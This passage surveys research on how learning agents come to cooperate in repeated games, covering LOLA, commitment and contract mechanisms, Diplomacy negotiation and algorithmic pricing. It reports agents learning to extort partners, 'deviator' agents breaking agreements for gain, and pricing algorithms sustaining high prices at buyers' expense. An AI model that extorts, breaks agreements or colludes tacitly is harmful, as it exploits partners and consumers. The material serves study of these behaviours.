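Naive learners do sometimes cooperate. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated two agents that use Q-learning, a method that other researchers have applied to setting prices. Each agent keeps a table of estimated long-run values, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s, where the state is what both agents did in the last round. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it updates the entry for the action it took:

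Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the agent's next actions a′. When α was low and γ was high, both agents learned something like win-stay, lose-shift and cooperated most of the time. Otherwise they became tolerant of defection, and permanent defection took over. Slow learning may help because each agent's behaviour then stays the same long enough for the other to learn how it responds.

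### A tit-for-tat built from trained policies

Most games have no single move labelled "cooperate". Cooperating may take a long sequence of actions, and many sequences may be equally cooperative. Lerer and Peysakhovich extended tit-for-tat to such games by training two policies and a rule for switching between them.

The agent learns both policies by playing against a copy of itself. When each copy receives only its own reward, training produces a defecting policy. When each receives the sum of both rewards, training produces a cooperative one. The agent then meets an unknown partner and starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's actions, it estimates the partner's gain from choosing that action, a, instead of the action that the cooperative policy prescribes, a_C:

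d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C)

In this formula, Q is the partner's expected total reward if both agents cooperate from the next step on. The agent adds up these gains, and when the total exceeds a threshold, it defects for k steps and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more from the punishment than it gained.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, with exact estimates, the partner does best by cooperating whenever V_C − V_D > d*/δ. V_C and V_D are the partner's totals from lasting cooperation and lasting defection, and d* is the largest possible gain from one deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, d* is 1 and V_C − V_D is 1/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes δ > 1/2, the same as for the trigger strategy. At δ = 0.8, two rounds of punishment are enough.

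They tested the method in a grid game called Coins and in a modified Atari game that the agents learned to play from pixels. Measuring defection by its value was important because a rule that compared actions would punish a partner for cooperating in a slightly different way.

The agent needs to observe the state and its partner's actions. While training against its copy, it also needs to observe the copy's rewards. Its designers fix the switching rule, so it is committed to a conditional strategy even though it learned the two policies. The method also assumes that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total reward in the same way. Foerster and colleagues object that reciprocity in such agents comes from the agents' designers rather than from learning.

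### Anticipating the co-player's learning

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule instead. In their method, LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), an agent chooses the policy change that would serve it best after the co-player's next learning step.

Let θ_A and θ_B be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V_A and V_B their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ_A in the direction that raises V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA agent tries to raise V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), where Δθ_B = η∇_B V_B is the step that a naive B would take. The symbol ∇_B stands for the rate of change with respect to B's policy, and η is B's step size. For small steps, this gives the update

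θ_A ← θ_A + κ∇_A V_A + κη(∇_B V_A)ᵀ∇_A∇_B V_B

where κ is A's own step size. The first two terms make up the naive update. The last one combines how much a change in B's policy would benefit A with how much A's policy affects the direction in which B learns.

An example shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose B cooperates half the time whatever A does, while A cooperates with probability p after B cooperates and q after B defects, both currently 0.5. If payoffs are averaged over a long game, the naive part of the update lowers p and q at a rate of 0.5 each, because cooperating lowers A's payoff and B doesn't respond. But the gap between p and q determines whether B will learn to cooperate, and B's cooperation raises A's payoff by 2. The last term therefore adds 4η to the rate for p and subtracts 4η from the rate for q. With η = 0.25, p rises at a rate of 0.5 and q falls at a rate of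 1.5, so A moves towards tit-for-tat.

In the experiments, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. They also did so, with more noise, when they had to estimate the terms of the update from sampled play. A LOLA agent earned more than a naive learner, and agents using more elaborate versions of the same idea could not exploit it. Because an agent will not usually have direct access to its co-player's policy, Foerster and colleagues also had LOLA agents estimate that policy from the co-player's behaviour. The agents still learned to cooperate in a grid game.

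The main weakness of LOLA is its assumption that the co-player is naive, which is wrong for both agents when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other's learning without having to adapt to being shaped itself. LOLA can also push agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached, since its last term may not be zero there.

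Later methods try to fix these faults. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA addresses the inconsistency between two LOLA agents, and SOS combines LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces another variant of LOLA. It also notes that the original LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat with tabular policies, which store a separate probability of cooperating for each situation.

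Other researchers train a "meta-learner" over a period long enough for its co-player to update its policy many times. The meta-learner can then discover by experience how to influence those updates, without a model of the co-player's learning step. The designer has to choose which agent learns slowly and which learns quickly.

### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used neither a model of the co-player's learning nor assigned roles. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds, with payoffs 1 lower than those used here. The policy was a small neural network that took in the whole history of the game, so it could adapt to its co-player during play without changing its weights. Machine-learning researchers call this *in-context learning*.

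Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed rule with one round of memory. Such a rule consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew all five at random for each opponent. The agents received no information about whom they were playing.

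The fixed rules are pre-committed conditional strategies, since their moves depend on what the learner does but the rules never change. The chance that a rule's four later probabilities all lie within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's is only one in 10,000, so the learners did not simply copy a reciprocator they met often.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One, A2C, is a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy to raise the agent's own reward and treats other agents as part of the environment. The other, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward in a game. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead for each possible move and favours moves with higher simulated reward. It plays more games this way, retrains the network on all the data collected so far, and repeats the process 30 times.

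With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The results are averaged over ten runs with different random starting points. Because every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, backward induction would rule out cooperation between fully rational players. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for networks of this size to behave roughly as if the game had no end.

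The researchers then removed one feature of the training at a time. When the learning agents trained only with each other, they ended in mutual defection. They also ended in mutual defection when they still played against opponents with fixed rules but knew which opponent they faced. In that version, each agent received either the probabilities that defined a fixed opponent's rule or a signal that the opponent was another learner.

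The second result differs from the finding that greater transparency helped cooperation among programs that read one another's code. Those programs learned how the other would behave and could make their own move depend on it, whereas the signal here revealed only that the co-player was a learner. An agent that receives its opponent's rule has no need to discover it during play, and Weis and colleagues conclude that it therefore never develops a general ability to adapt. Against another learner, it is then in much the same position as an ordinary naive learner.

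### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To explain why the varied pool works, Weis and colleagues tested a chain of causes proposed in earlier work on agents that anticipate each other's learning. They trained agents separately for each step, mainly with the predictive method.

They first trained an agent only against the random fixed rules and then tested it against particular ones. Because training against varied partners had taught it to adapt, the agent quickly found the best response to each rule within a single game.

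Next, Weis and colleagues froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, but it could no longer learn from one game to the next. The new agent learned to extort it, drawing out cooperation while keeping the larger share of the gain. The extorting agent's payoff averaged about 1.9 per round, slightly less than it would have received from mutual cooperation. With A2C, it averaged about 2.25, but the researchers suspect it had found a more complicated way to exploit its particular opponent.

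Finally, they took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.

This last step depends on the agents being able to change, since two agents that stick to extortionate rules drive each other into mutual defection. If B returns 80 percent of A's cooperation, each cooperative move lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises it by almost 1.6 in the next round, so A's training favours more cooperation. The same is true for B. Extortion therefore gives each agent an incentive to cooperate, which naive learners lacked when paired with each other, and further training can remove the unequal terms.

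The evidence for this step is weaker with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later switched to mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. A2C agents that trained with the full pool converged to cooperation, which suggests that continued contact with the fixed rules stabilises cooperation.

The separate tests show that each step can occur, but they don't prove that agents in the mixed pool go through the same steps in the same order. In games from early in mixed training, agents tried to extort each other at the start and became more cooperative later in the game, which fits the explanation. They mostly defected against fixed rules that did not resemble tit-for-tat, so they had not become unconditional cooperators. Weis and colleagues do not report a forced-deviation test on pairs that had finished training, which would be a more direct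 check.

They suggest that the result may carry over to large language models, because these models also learn in context and train on varied behaviour. The experiments cover only one game and small networks.

### Learning to reciprocate from one's own reward

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea of switching between two policies. Unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, theirs does not need to see another agent's rewards. It observes the state and both agents' actions, and learns to predict how the co-player will respond to each action it might take.

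The agent estimates its partner's interests by imagining that the two have swapped places. If Q(s, a, b) is the agent's own value when it plays a and the co-player plays b, and b̂(a) is the predicted response to a, its cooperative policy maximises

Q(s, a, b) + w × Q(s, b̂(a), a)

where w is the weight it gives to the co-player. The second term is what the agent would receive if it had made the co-player's move and the co-player had made its own. To obtain a defecting policy, the agent subtracts this term instead of adding it. The two agents must have the same actions and the same kind of game, but their payoffs may differ in size.

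In the prisoner's dilemma that Morri and colleagues use, each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the other player receives 0. In a single round with w = 1, an agent that expects its co-player to cooperate scores 3 + 3 = 6 by cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 by defecting. If it expects defection, it scores 0 + 4 = 4 by cooperating and 1 + 1 = 2 by defecting. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates even with a known defector, which makes it easy to exploit.

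A switching rule is meant to prevent this. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse the co-player's moves are for it than the moves its own cooperative policy would have made. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for K steps, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

Morri and colleagues tested the agents in a small simulated world and in three repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the traveler's dilemma. In the stag hunt, two agents do best by hunting together, but an agent that hunts alone does badly. In the traveler's dilemma, each agent names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the agent that named it and a penalty of 2 for the other.

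Two agents with only the cooperative policy reached the best joint outcome in all three games when they played each other. To test the method with a self-interested partner, Morri and colleagues paired it with an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO had achieved some of the lowest joint rewards when playing against itself.

| Game | Two PPO agents, joint reward | Cooperative policy only against PPO | Switching agent with PPO, trained beforehand, joint reward | Switching agent with PPO, both learning, joint reward | Best possible joint reward |
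|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.7 for the cooperator, 3.7 for PPO | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2.9 for the cooperator, 3.8 for PPO | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 4.9 for the cooperator, 8.5 for PPO | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

Without switching, the PPO agent exploited the cooperator, but with switching it learned to cooperate, even when both agents were learning at the same time. Results from the stag hunt are weaker evidence about exploitation than results from the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent whose partner hunts stag does best by hunting stag too.

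Results were less clear in the simulated world, CleanUp-Lite. Two agents earn rewards by picking apples, but apples grow only if one of them cleans a river, which earns nothing. The agents can also zap each other. Average joint reward was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 for a PPO agent with a switching partner and 18 for one with a purely cooperative partner. The error ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain. The PPO agent cleaned somewhat more when paired with the switching agent, but the switching agent attempted nearly twice as many zaps as the purely cooperative version. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

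### Partners unlike those in training

Good results between agents that trained together may depend on habits they share. The following tests used a different kind of partner.

| Agent | What it observes | What binds it | Training partners | Partner in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Past moves and the co-player's policy, or an estimate of it | Its learning rule | The test partner, since it learns during play | Several other learning algorithms | Highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma |
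| Adaptive agent of Weis and colleagues | All past moves | Frozen weights | Random fixed rules | A new agent that trained against it | The new agent extorted it |
| Cooperative policy of Morri and colleagues | The state and both agents' moves | A fixed cooperative policy | A copy of itself | A PPO agent that was still learning | The PPO agent exploited it |
| Switching agent of Morri and colleagues, trained beforehand | The state and both agents' moves | Frozen policies and a switching rule | A copy of itself | A PPO agent that was still learning | Near-full cooperation |

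The adaptive agent and the switching agent both had frozen weights and faced a partner that was still learning. Only the adaptive agent was exploited, because it was committed to finding a best response, so its partner could learn which behaviour would get the most cooperation from it. The switching agent was committed to punishing defection, so its partner earned most by cooperating.

The switching agent succeeded against PPO, but other partners might still exploit it. A partner might learn to keep its defections just below the threshold, or to accept an occasional punishment in exchange for several defections. In Morri and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a partner gains 1 from each defection against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of punishment. If m defections pass before the agent punishes, K must be greater than about m/2 to deter a patient partner. The designer chooses both K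 and the threshold, and the method has no theorem like Lerer and Peysakhovich's to guarantee that these values are right.

If two reciprocators follow different rules, one could also treat the other's punishment as a fresh defection, and they may then take turns punishing each other, as two tit-for-tat players do after a mistake. Neither Weis and colleagues nor Morri and colleagues paired their agents with reciprocators from another method, and Morri and colleagues report no games between two switching agents.

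### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

Better training cannot entirely solve the problem of unfamiliar partners. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every adaptive partner, even if each partner would cooperate with an agent that used some simple strategy.

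In their setting, Alice knows her payoffs, sees every past move and must learn how to play with Bob, whose strategy she doesn't know. They measure her *regret*, the difference between her average payoff and what she would have received by playing the best single action from the start, taking into account how Bob would have responded to it.

Some Bobs make the task impossible. Suppose one possible Bob cooperates only as long as Alice plays action 1, another cooperates only as long as she plays action 2, and each punishes any other choice forever. Alice cannot find out which Bob she faces without risking permanent punishment.

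Loftin and Oliehoek therefore exclude partners that never forgive. They require Bob to be *open-ended*, which means that if Alice settles on an action for good, her long-run average payoff is the same whatever happened before. Earlier guarantees relied on the stronger assumption that Bob is *flexible*, which means that Alice can judge any action by trying it for a number of rounds that does not grow as the game goes on.

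Many ordinary learners are not flexible. In fictitious play, for example, Bob chooses the best reply to how often Alice has played each action over all past rounds. If Alice has played one action for 1,000 rounds, she may need to play another for more than 1,000 rounds before Bob changes his response. This delay grows in proportion to the number of rounds she spent on the first action.

The proof uses a game in which both agents choose among N actions and Alice receives 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If Alice never stops experimenting, Bob can predict how long she will probably stay with each action. He plays at random until she has stayed longer than that, then matches her. She almost always switches too early, so on average they match in only one of every N rounds. If she had stayed with any one action permanently, she would eventually have received 1 in every round.

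If Alice eventually stops experimenting, Bob can play at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches only the action that she was least likely to settle on. She will probably have chosen a different one and will never discover what she missed. Combining the two cases gives a regret of at least

½((N − 2)/N − ε)²

for any learning algorithm and some open-ended Bob, where ε can be as small as one likes. With three actions the bound is close to 0.06, with ten it is close to 0.32, and with very many it approaches 0.5.

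This Bob knows Alice's algorithm and designs his strategy to defeat it. If Alice decides at random whether she will ever stop experimenting, his strategy may be impossible for any computer program to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether the result holds when both agents must be computable. They suggest looking for guarantees against partners that adapt only when adapting makes sense given their beliefs about Alice.

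Weis and colleagues' agents faced a much easier task. If a partner's rule depends only on the previous round and gives some chance of either move in every situation, the start of the game soon has little effect on its play, so every such partner is flexible. The other learners in the pool were changing in response to the same kinds of opponents. Training did not require an agent to stay patient with a slow partner or to avoid a single mistake that a partner would never forgive. Cooperation within the pool is therefore compatible with the impossibility result, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation with slow or unforgiving partners.

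### Learning a population's conventions

An agent might do better if it could first watch its future partners cooperate with one another. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, analyse this case for populations that meet two conditions. Each member must be *consistent*, meaning that it earns nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against its partner's actual moves. Members must also be *compatible*, meaning that any two do about as well together as in some Nash equilibrium of the single round, where no other Nash equilibrium of that round is better for both agents.

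A newcomer without prior observations can still fail. Members might begin with a sequence of moves from which each learns what the other wants. If the newcomer gets the sequence wrong, its partner switches to a cautious strategy. If the sequence lasts five rounds and each agent has two actions, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and in the worst case the newcomer must have seen about 900 of them to keep its chance of failure below 10 percent.

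Loftin and colleagues propose that the newcomer imitate members of the population for a short opening period and then commit to a strategy based on how the two have played. The partner is consistent, so it will choose a good reply to this strategy, and its payoff will be nearly as high as it was during the opening. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the opening, but not with the length of the whole game. If each player has two actions, a three-round opening has 64 possible histories, whereas a 100-round game has more than 10⁶⁰.

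The consistency condition rules out most of the reciprocity discussed so far. It compares an agent's payoff with what another action would have earned if the partner's moves had stayed the same, which is also how a naive learner evaluates its options. Two tit-for-tat players that cooperate for 100 rounds each receive 200, but always defecting against the same moves would have earned 300, so neither player is consistent. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that mutual defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which neither agent has this kind of regret. In that game, a newcomer and a partner that always defect can meet Loftin and colleagues' guarantee.

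## Experiments with trained agents that can make binding agreements

Besides changing how agents learn or who they learn with, researchers can change the game by letting agents make agreements before they act. Agents can then learn to cooperate without remembering past moves, as long as something enforces the agreements. In the experiments below, enforcement comes from the environment, a payment or retaliation by other agents.

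### Committing to a joint plan

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, describe a *Markov commitment game*, which adds two stages before each move. In the first, all agents observe the current state and each proposes an action for itself. In the second, each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the resulting joint plan. If every agent commits, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, they all choose their actions independently.

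Agents commit to a plan that everyone can already see, so they do not need to read each other's code, and they avoid the circularity of two promises that depend on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each agent proposes to cooperate, commits only if the other has proposed the same, and defects if there is no agreement. Both then receive 2. An agent that proposes defection or refuses to commit receives at most 1, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as with other conditional commitments.

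### Learning what others will accept

Each agent learns separate policies for proposing, for committing, and for acting when there is no agreement. Let m be a joint proposal, P(m) its probability, and C(m) the probability that both agents commit to it. Agent A's expected total reward is then

V_A = Σ P(m) × [C(m) × Q_A(m) + (1 − C(m)) × Q_A(no deal)]

where the sum is over all joint proposals, Q_A(m) is A's expected total if the agents carry out the plan, and Q_A(no deal) is its expected total if they act independently.

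A's proposal affects this value by changing both what the agents will do under an agreement and the chance that B commits. Unlike a naive learner, A calculates how its proposal changes B's probability of committing, and includes this in its own update. Zhu and colleagues call this method *differentiable commitment learning*. A LOLA agent anticipates how its co-player's policy will change through learning, whereas here A anticipates how B's current policy will respond to an offer. A decision to commit is either yes or no, so it has no slope. Zhu and colleagues therefore train with a smooth approximation to it.

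Suppose that both agents defect without an agreement, that B always proposes cooperation, and that A always commits. Early in training, B might commit half the time whatever A proposes. Proposing cooperation then earns A an average of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 more than having no agreement, and proposing defection earns it 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 more, so A learns to propose defection. Later, B might commit to mutual cooperation 90 percent of the time and to being exploited only 10 percent of the time. Proposing cooperation then earns A 0.9 more and proposing defection only 0.2 more, so A learns to propose cooperation.

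Agents may settle on defection before they reach this stage. Zhu and colleagues therefore also test a version that adds a penalty during training whenever the proposals would leave any agent worse off than no deal. In the example, this discourages A from proposing defection even before B has learned to refuse. The penalty makes A's proposals depend partly on B's reward, although both agents can still reject any plan.

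A needs B's policies for these calculations. It has direct access to them in the centralised version of the method and estimates them from B's behaviour in the decentralised version.

### What the agents learned

Zhu and colleagues first tested the method in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3 lower than those used here. Agents trained with each other learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. The decentralised version also reached mutual cooperation, but its results fluctuated more during training.

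Agents trained independently with PPO defected, as did agents that could agree on payments to each other, using a method described below. In a third comparison, agents could follow or ignore the recommendations of a mediator trained to maximise the total reward. This mediator came second, but a version constrained to keep agents willing to follow it settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

The second game takes place on a line of squares, with the agents starting at opposite ends. Each step that an agent takes towards the other's end adds 1 to its own reward per round and subtracts 2 from the other's, so staying on the starting square is like cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Zhu and colleagues used four squares, so if both agents move all the way to the opposite end, each loses 3 per round from then on. Only the agents using the new method learned to stay on their starting squares.

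Zhu and colleagues also tested a public goods game, in which every contribution of 1 adds 1.5 to a pool that all agents share equally. (The printed formula omits this division, but the reported totals fit only if it is included.) With the penalty, the agents agreed on a plan more than 99 percent of the time, but the plans did not always require everyone to contribute. Each contribution raises the total reward by 0.5, so the total shows roughly how many agents contributed.

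| Agents | Total reward | Implied number of contributors | Fewest contributors needed for each to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.491 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.989 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.659 | 7.3 | 7 |

The agents seem to have agreed on plans with close to the fewest contributors that still left each contributor better off than with no deal. With four contributors out of five, each contributor gains 0.2 and the free rider gains 1.2. The right to refuse therefore protected agents from losses but did not give them equal shares.

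### Agreements that cover several rounds

An agreement about one round cannot help if every possible plan for that round leaves someone worse off. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each agent can yield or insist. If only one yields, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. If both yield or both insist, each receives 0. In a single round, neither agent will commit to yielding, so both insist and receive 0.

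When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to plans for several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns yielding. Each agent then gains 1 every two rounds, or 8 over the experiment's 16 rounds if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues call this a tit-for-tat agreement, but in this report's terms it is a pair of fixed plans, because once the agents commit, neither one's moves depend on what the other does.

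Trigger strategies could support the same alternation without a binding agreement if the game had no known end and δ were at least 1/2, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But in a game of exactly 16 rounds, backward induction would rule out alternation without a binding plan. With a binding plan, alternation is still possible because the agent that benefits first cannot refuse to yield when its turn comes.

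### Contracts that change the payoffs

In the public goods and yielding games, everyone who committed could benefit from the actions in the plan. Sometimes no such plan exists. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives the example of an ambulance stuck behind other cars. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1. The total reward is higher if the cars let the ambulance pass, but the cars gain nothing by doing so, so the ambulance has to give them some of its reward in return.

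Their contracts specify a transfer of reward between the agents for each combination of state and actions, and can also include a payment on signing. The transfers always add up to zero. One agent proposes a contract at the start, any other agent can veto it, and an accepted contract lasts for the whole game. The agents can still choose any action, but they can't break the contract because the transfers happen automatically.

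In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract could require a defector to pay 1.5 to the other agent. If both defect, the payments cancel out. An agent that defects alone then receives 1.5 instead of 3, and the cooperator receives 1.5 instead of 0. Any transfer above 1, including this one, makes cooperating better whatever the other agent does.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents observe the full state and the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. This result is stronger than the folk theorems for repeated games and program games, under which both cooperation and defection can be equilibria. It requires contracts that can depend on every agent's actions, unless the next state always reveals who deviated.

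The proof relies on the proposer wanting to maximise the total because it can keep the whole gain. Without a contract, A and B each receive 1. A can propose the contract above and ask B to pay 1 for signing it. B then receives 2 − 1 = 1, the same as without a contract, and A receives 3. B cannot refuse this offer in equilibrium, because A would then do better by asking for 0.99, better still by asking for 0.999, and so on, without ever reaching a best demand.

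This guarantee requires a single proposer. If several agents can propose contracts during the game, one may steer play towards states where it can demand more from the next proposer, even if this lowers the total. Designers can limit the payments to make the outcome fairer, but Christoffersen and colleagues warn that this may also reduce the total.

### Training agents to use contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the ambulance problem, and two games in which agents collect apples, Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. In Cleanup, as in CleanUp-Lite, someone has to clean a river first. For each game, the researchers designed a small set of contracts that differed only in one number, which in Cleanup was the payment for each piece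 of waste removed.

Agents have difficulty learning to propose a contract before they know how they will behave under it. The researchers therefore split training into two phases, a method they call MOCA. In the first phase, the agents played under randomly chosen contracts and learned how to respond to each. In the second, the researchers froze this behaviour and trained the agents to propose, accept and reject contracts.

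In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes. In the ambulance problem and the apple games, MOCA did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the total reward, except in Harvest with two agents. There, agents trained separately without contracts did best, because they had enough space to stay out of each other's way. In the public goods game, MOCA did better than separate training but worse than the single controller, and contracts trained in one phase came closer to the controller's result. Letting agents give each other rewards without a contract was less effective, since a selfish agent has no reason to give a reward that doesn't oblige the recipient to do anything.

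When Zhu and colleagues tested MOCA in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents ended up defecting. They attribute this to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts and hand-written rules. This suggests that the theoretical guarantee is of limited help to learners unless a designer has already identified which behaviour to reward or penalise.

### Promises and retaliation in Diplomacy

An earlier study, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), examined agreements that agents could break. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, moving at the same time and often needing one another's support. The researchers started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They froze these policies and added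 negotiation algorithms they had designed themselves.

In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other in the next turn. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves both would make. The agents simulated what might happen with and without a deal. To choose exact moves, they calculated how much each deal would raise each agent's chance of winning, and looked for the deal where the product of the two gains was highest. By this measure, a deal that raises both chances by 4 percentage points is better than one that raises them by 7 and 2, because 4 × 4 is more than 7 × 2.

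Kramár and colleagues first made the agreements binding. They ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiating and silent agents. Negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones when they could agree on exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often when they could agree only on peace.

The researchers then made the agreements non-binding and introduced *deviators*, agents that could break them. The more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep an agreement but broke it itself whenever it expected to gain. These deviators won two to three times as often as negotiators that always kept their word.

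Kramár and colleagues tested two trigger strategies as defences against deviators. Some agents stopped making agreements with any agent that had broken one with them, which reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others, called *sanctioning agents*, retaliated for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

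A deviator can respond by waiting for a better opportunity. The researchers therefore optimised one to break an agreement only when the immediate gain was large enough and its partners were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tried different thresholds for both conditions and ran more than 40,000 games for each combination, with the deviator facing six sanctioning agents. With peace agreements, the best deviator won only 1.7 percent more often than the sanctioning agents. It kept 99.8 percent of its agreements, and its first breach came on average in turn 82, in games that lasted an average of 101 turns. With agreements on exact moves, the best deviator won only 1.0 percent more often and kept 99.7 percent of its agreements.

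Other researchers have worked on less restricted negotiation, like that of human players. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Meta's Cicero system, which beat many human players while negotiating in ordinary language. Kramár and colleagues suggested that future work train negotiation and play together, and Zhu and colleagues have since done this, though in much smaller games and with agreements that agents cannot break. Later experiments also let language models propose contracts.

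### What happens without enforcement

| Agreement | What the agents observe | What enforces it | Training partners | Evidence about play without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | The state and all proposals | The environment carries out the plan | Each other | Agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma when there is no agreement |
| Contract | Features of the state and the contract in force | Automatic payments | Each other | Agents trained without contracts earn less in most of the games |
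| Diplomacy agreement | The board, their agreements and any breaches | Retaliation by other agents | None while negotiating, since their policies were frozen | Deviators win two to three times as often when nobody retaliates |

The evidence is clearest for joint plans. In the prisoner's dilemma, Zhu and colleagues' agents almost always cooperated under an agreement but learned to almost never cooperate without one. This is because the learning rule updates the policy for independent action only after rounds without an agreement, when defecting earns a higher reward. If the environment stopped enforcing plans and the agents went back to acting independently, they would defect immediately.

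The comparison with separately trained agents does not show how agents trained with contracts would behave without them. In the prisoner's dilemma, some of the random contracts used in training have transfers too small to make cooperation worthwhile, so the agents have probably learned to defect under those contracts. If so, they would also defect when they observed that no contract was in force. If the payments stopped but the agents still observed a valid contract, they would keep cooperating as long as their policies were frozen. Further training would teach them to defect, because defecting would again earn more.

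Of the three kinds of agreement, only those in Diplomacy have been shown to last without outside enforcement, and they still depend on agents being willing to retaliate. The test used one agent optimised to break agreements against six agents whose responses were fixed by their designers. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of agents that punish breaches is only close to an equilibrium. Retaliating also hurts the agent that does it, so agents that continued to learn might stop punishing breaches or begin to break agreements themselves. The researchers suggest that playing several games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate, since an agent that broke an agreement near the end of one game could be punished in the next.

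## Pricing algorithms in simulations and in real markets

Sellers competing for the same customers face a prisoner's dilemma. They all earn more if everyone charges high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the others. High prices are therefore a form of cooperation among sellers at the buyers' expense.

Antitrust authorities typically act against explicit agreements, so algorithms that keep prices high without communicating could escape enforcement. Economists reserve *collusion* for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments. Without punishment, high prices may only mean that a seller has missed a chance to profit by undercutting. Collusion is hard to distinguish from such missed chances in a real market, but in a simulation researchers can read each algorithm's complete strategy, force one algorithm to deviate from its usual price, and observe how the others respond.

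### Two algorithms that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that set prices by Q-learning. The sellers offer similar products, each with a unit cost of 1, and choose their prices p₁ and p₂ at the same time. Seller 1's sales are

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25))

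and its profit is p₁ − 1 times its sales. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.473, and the price that maximises joint profit, the monopoly price, is 1.925. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show that these two prices alone already form a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the Nash price. If only one charges the Nash price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

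Calvano and colleagues let each algorithm choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. Each algorithm observes both prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and its table has 3,375 entries, one for each combination of state and price. Nothing binds it to a price or a strategy. It trains only with the other algorithm, which is learning at the same time.

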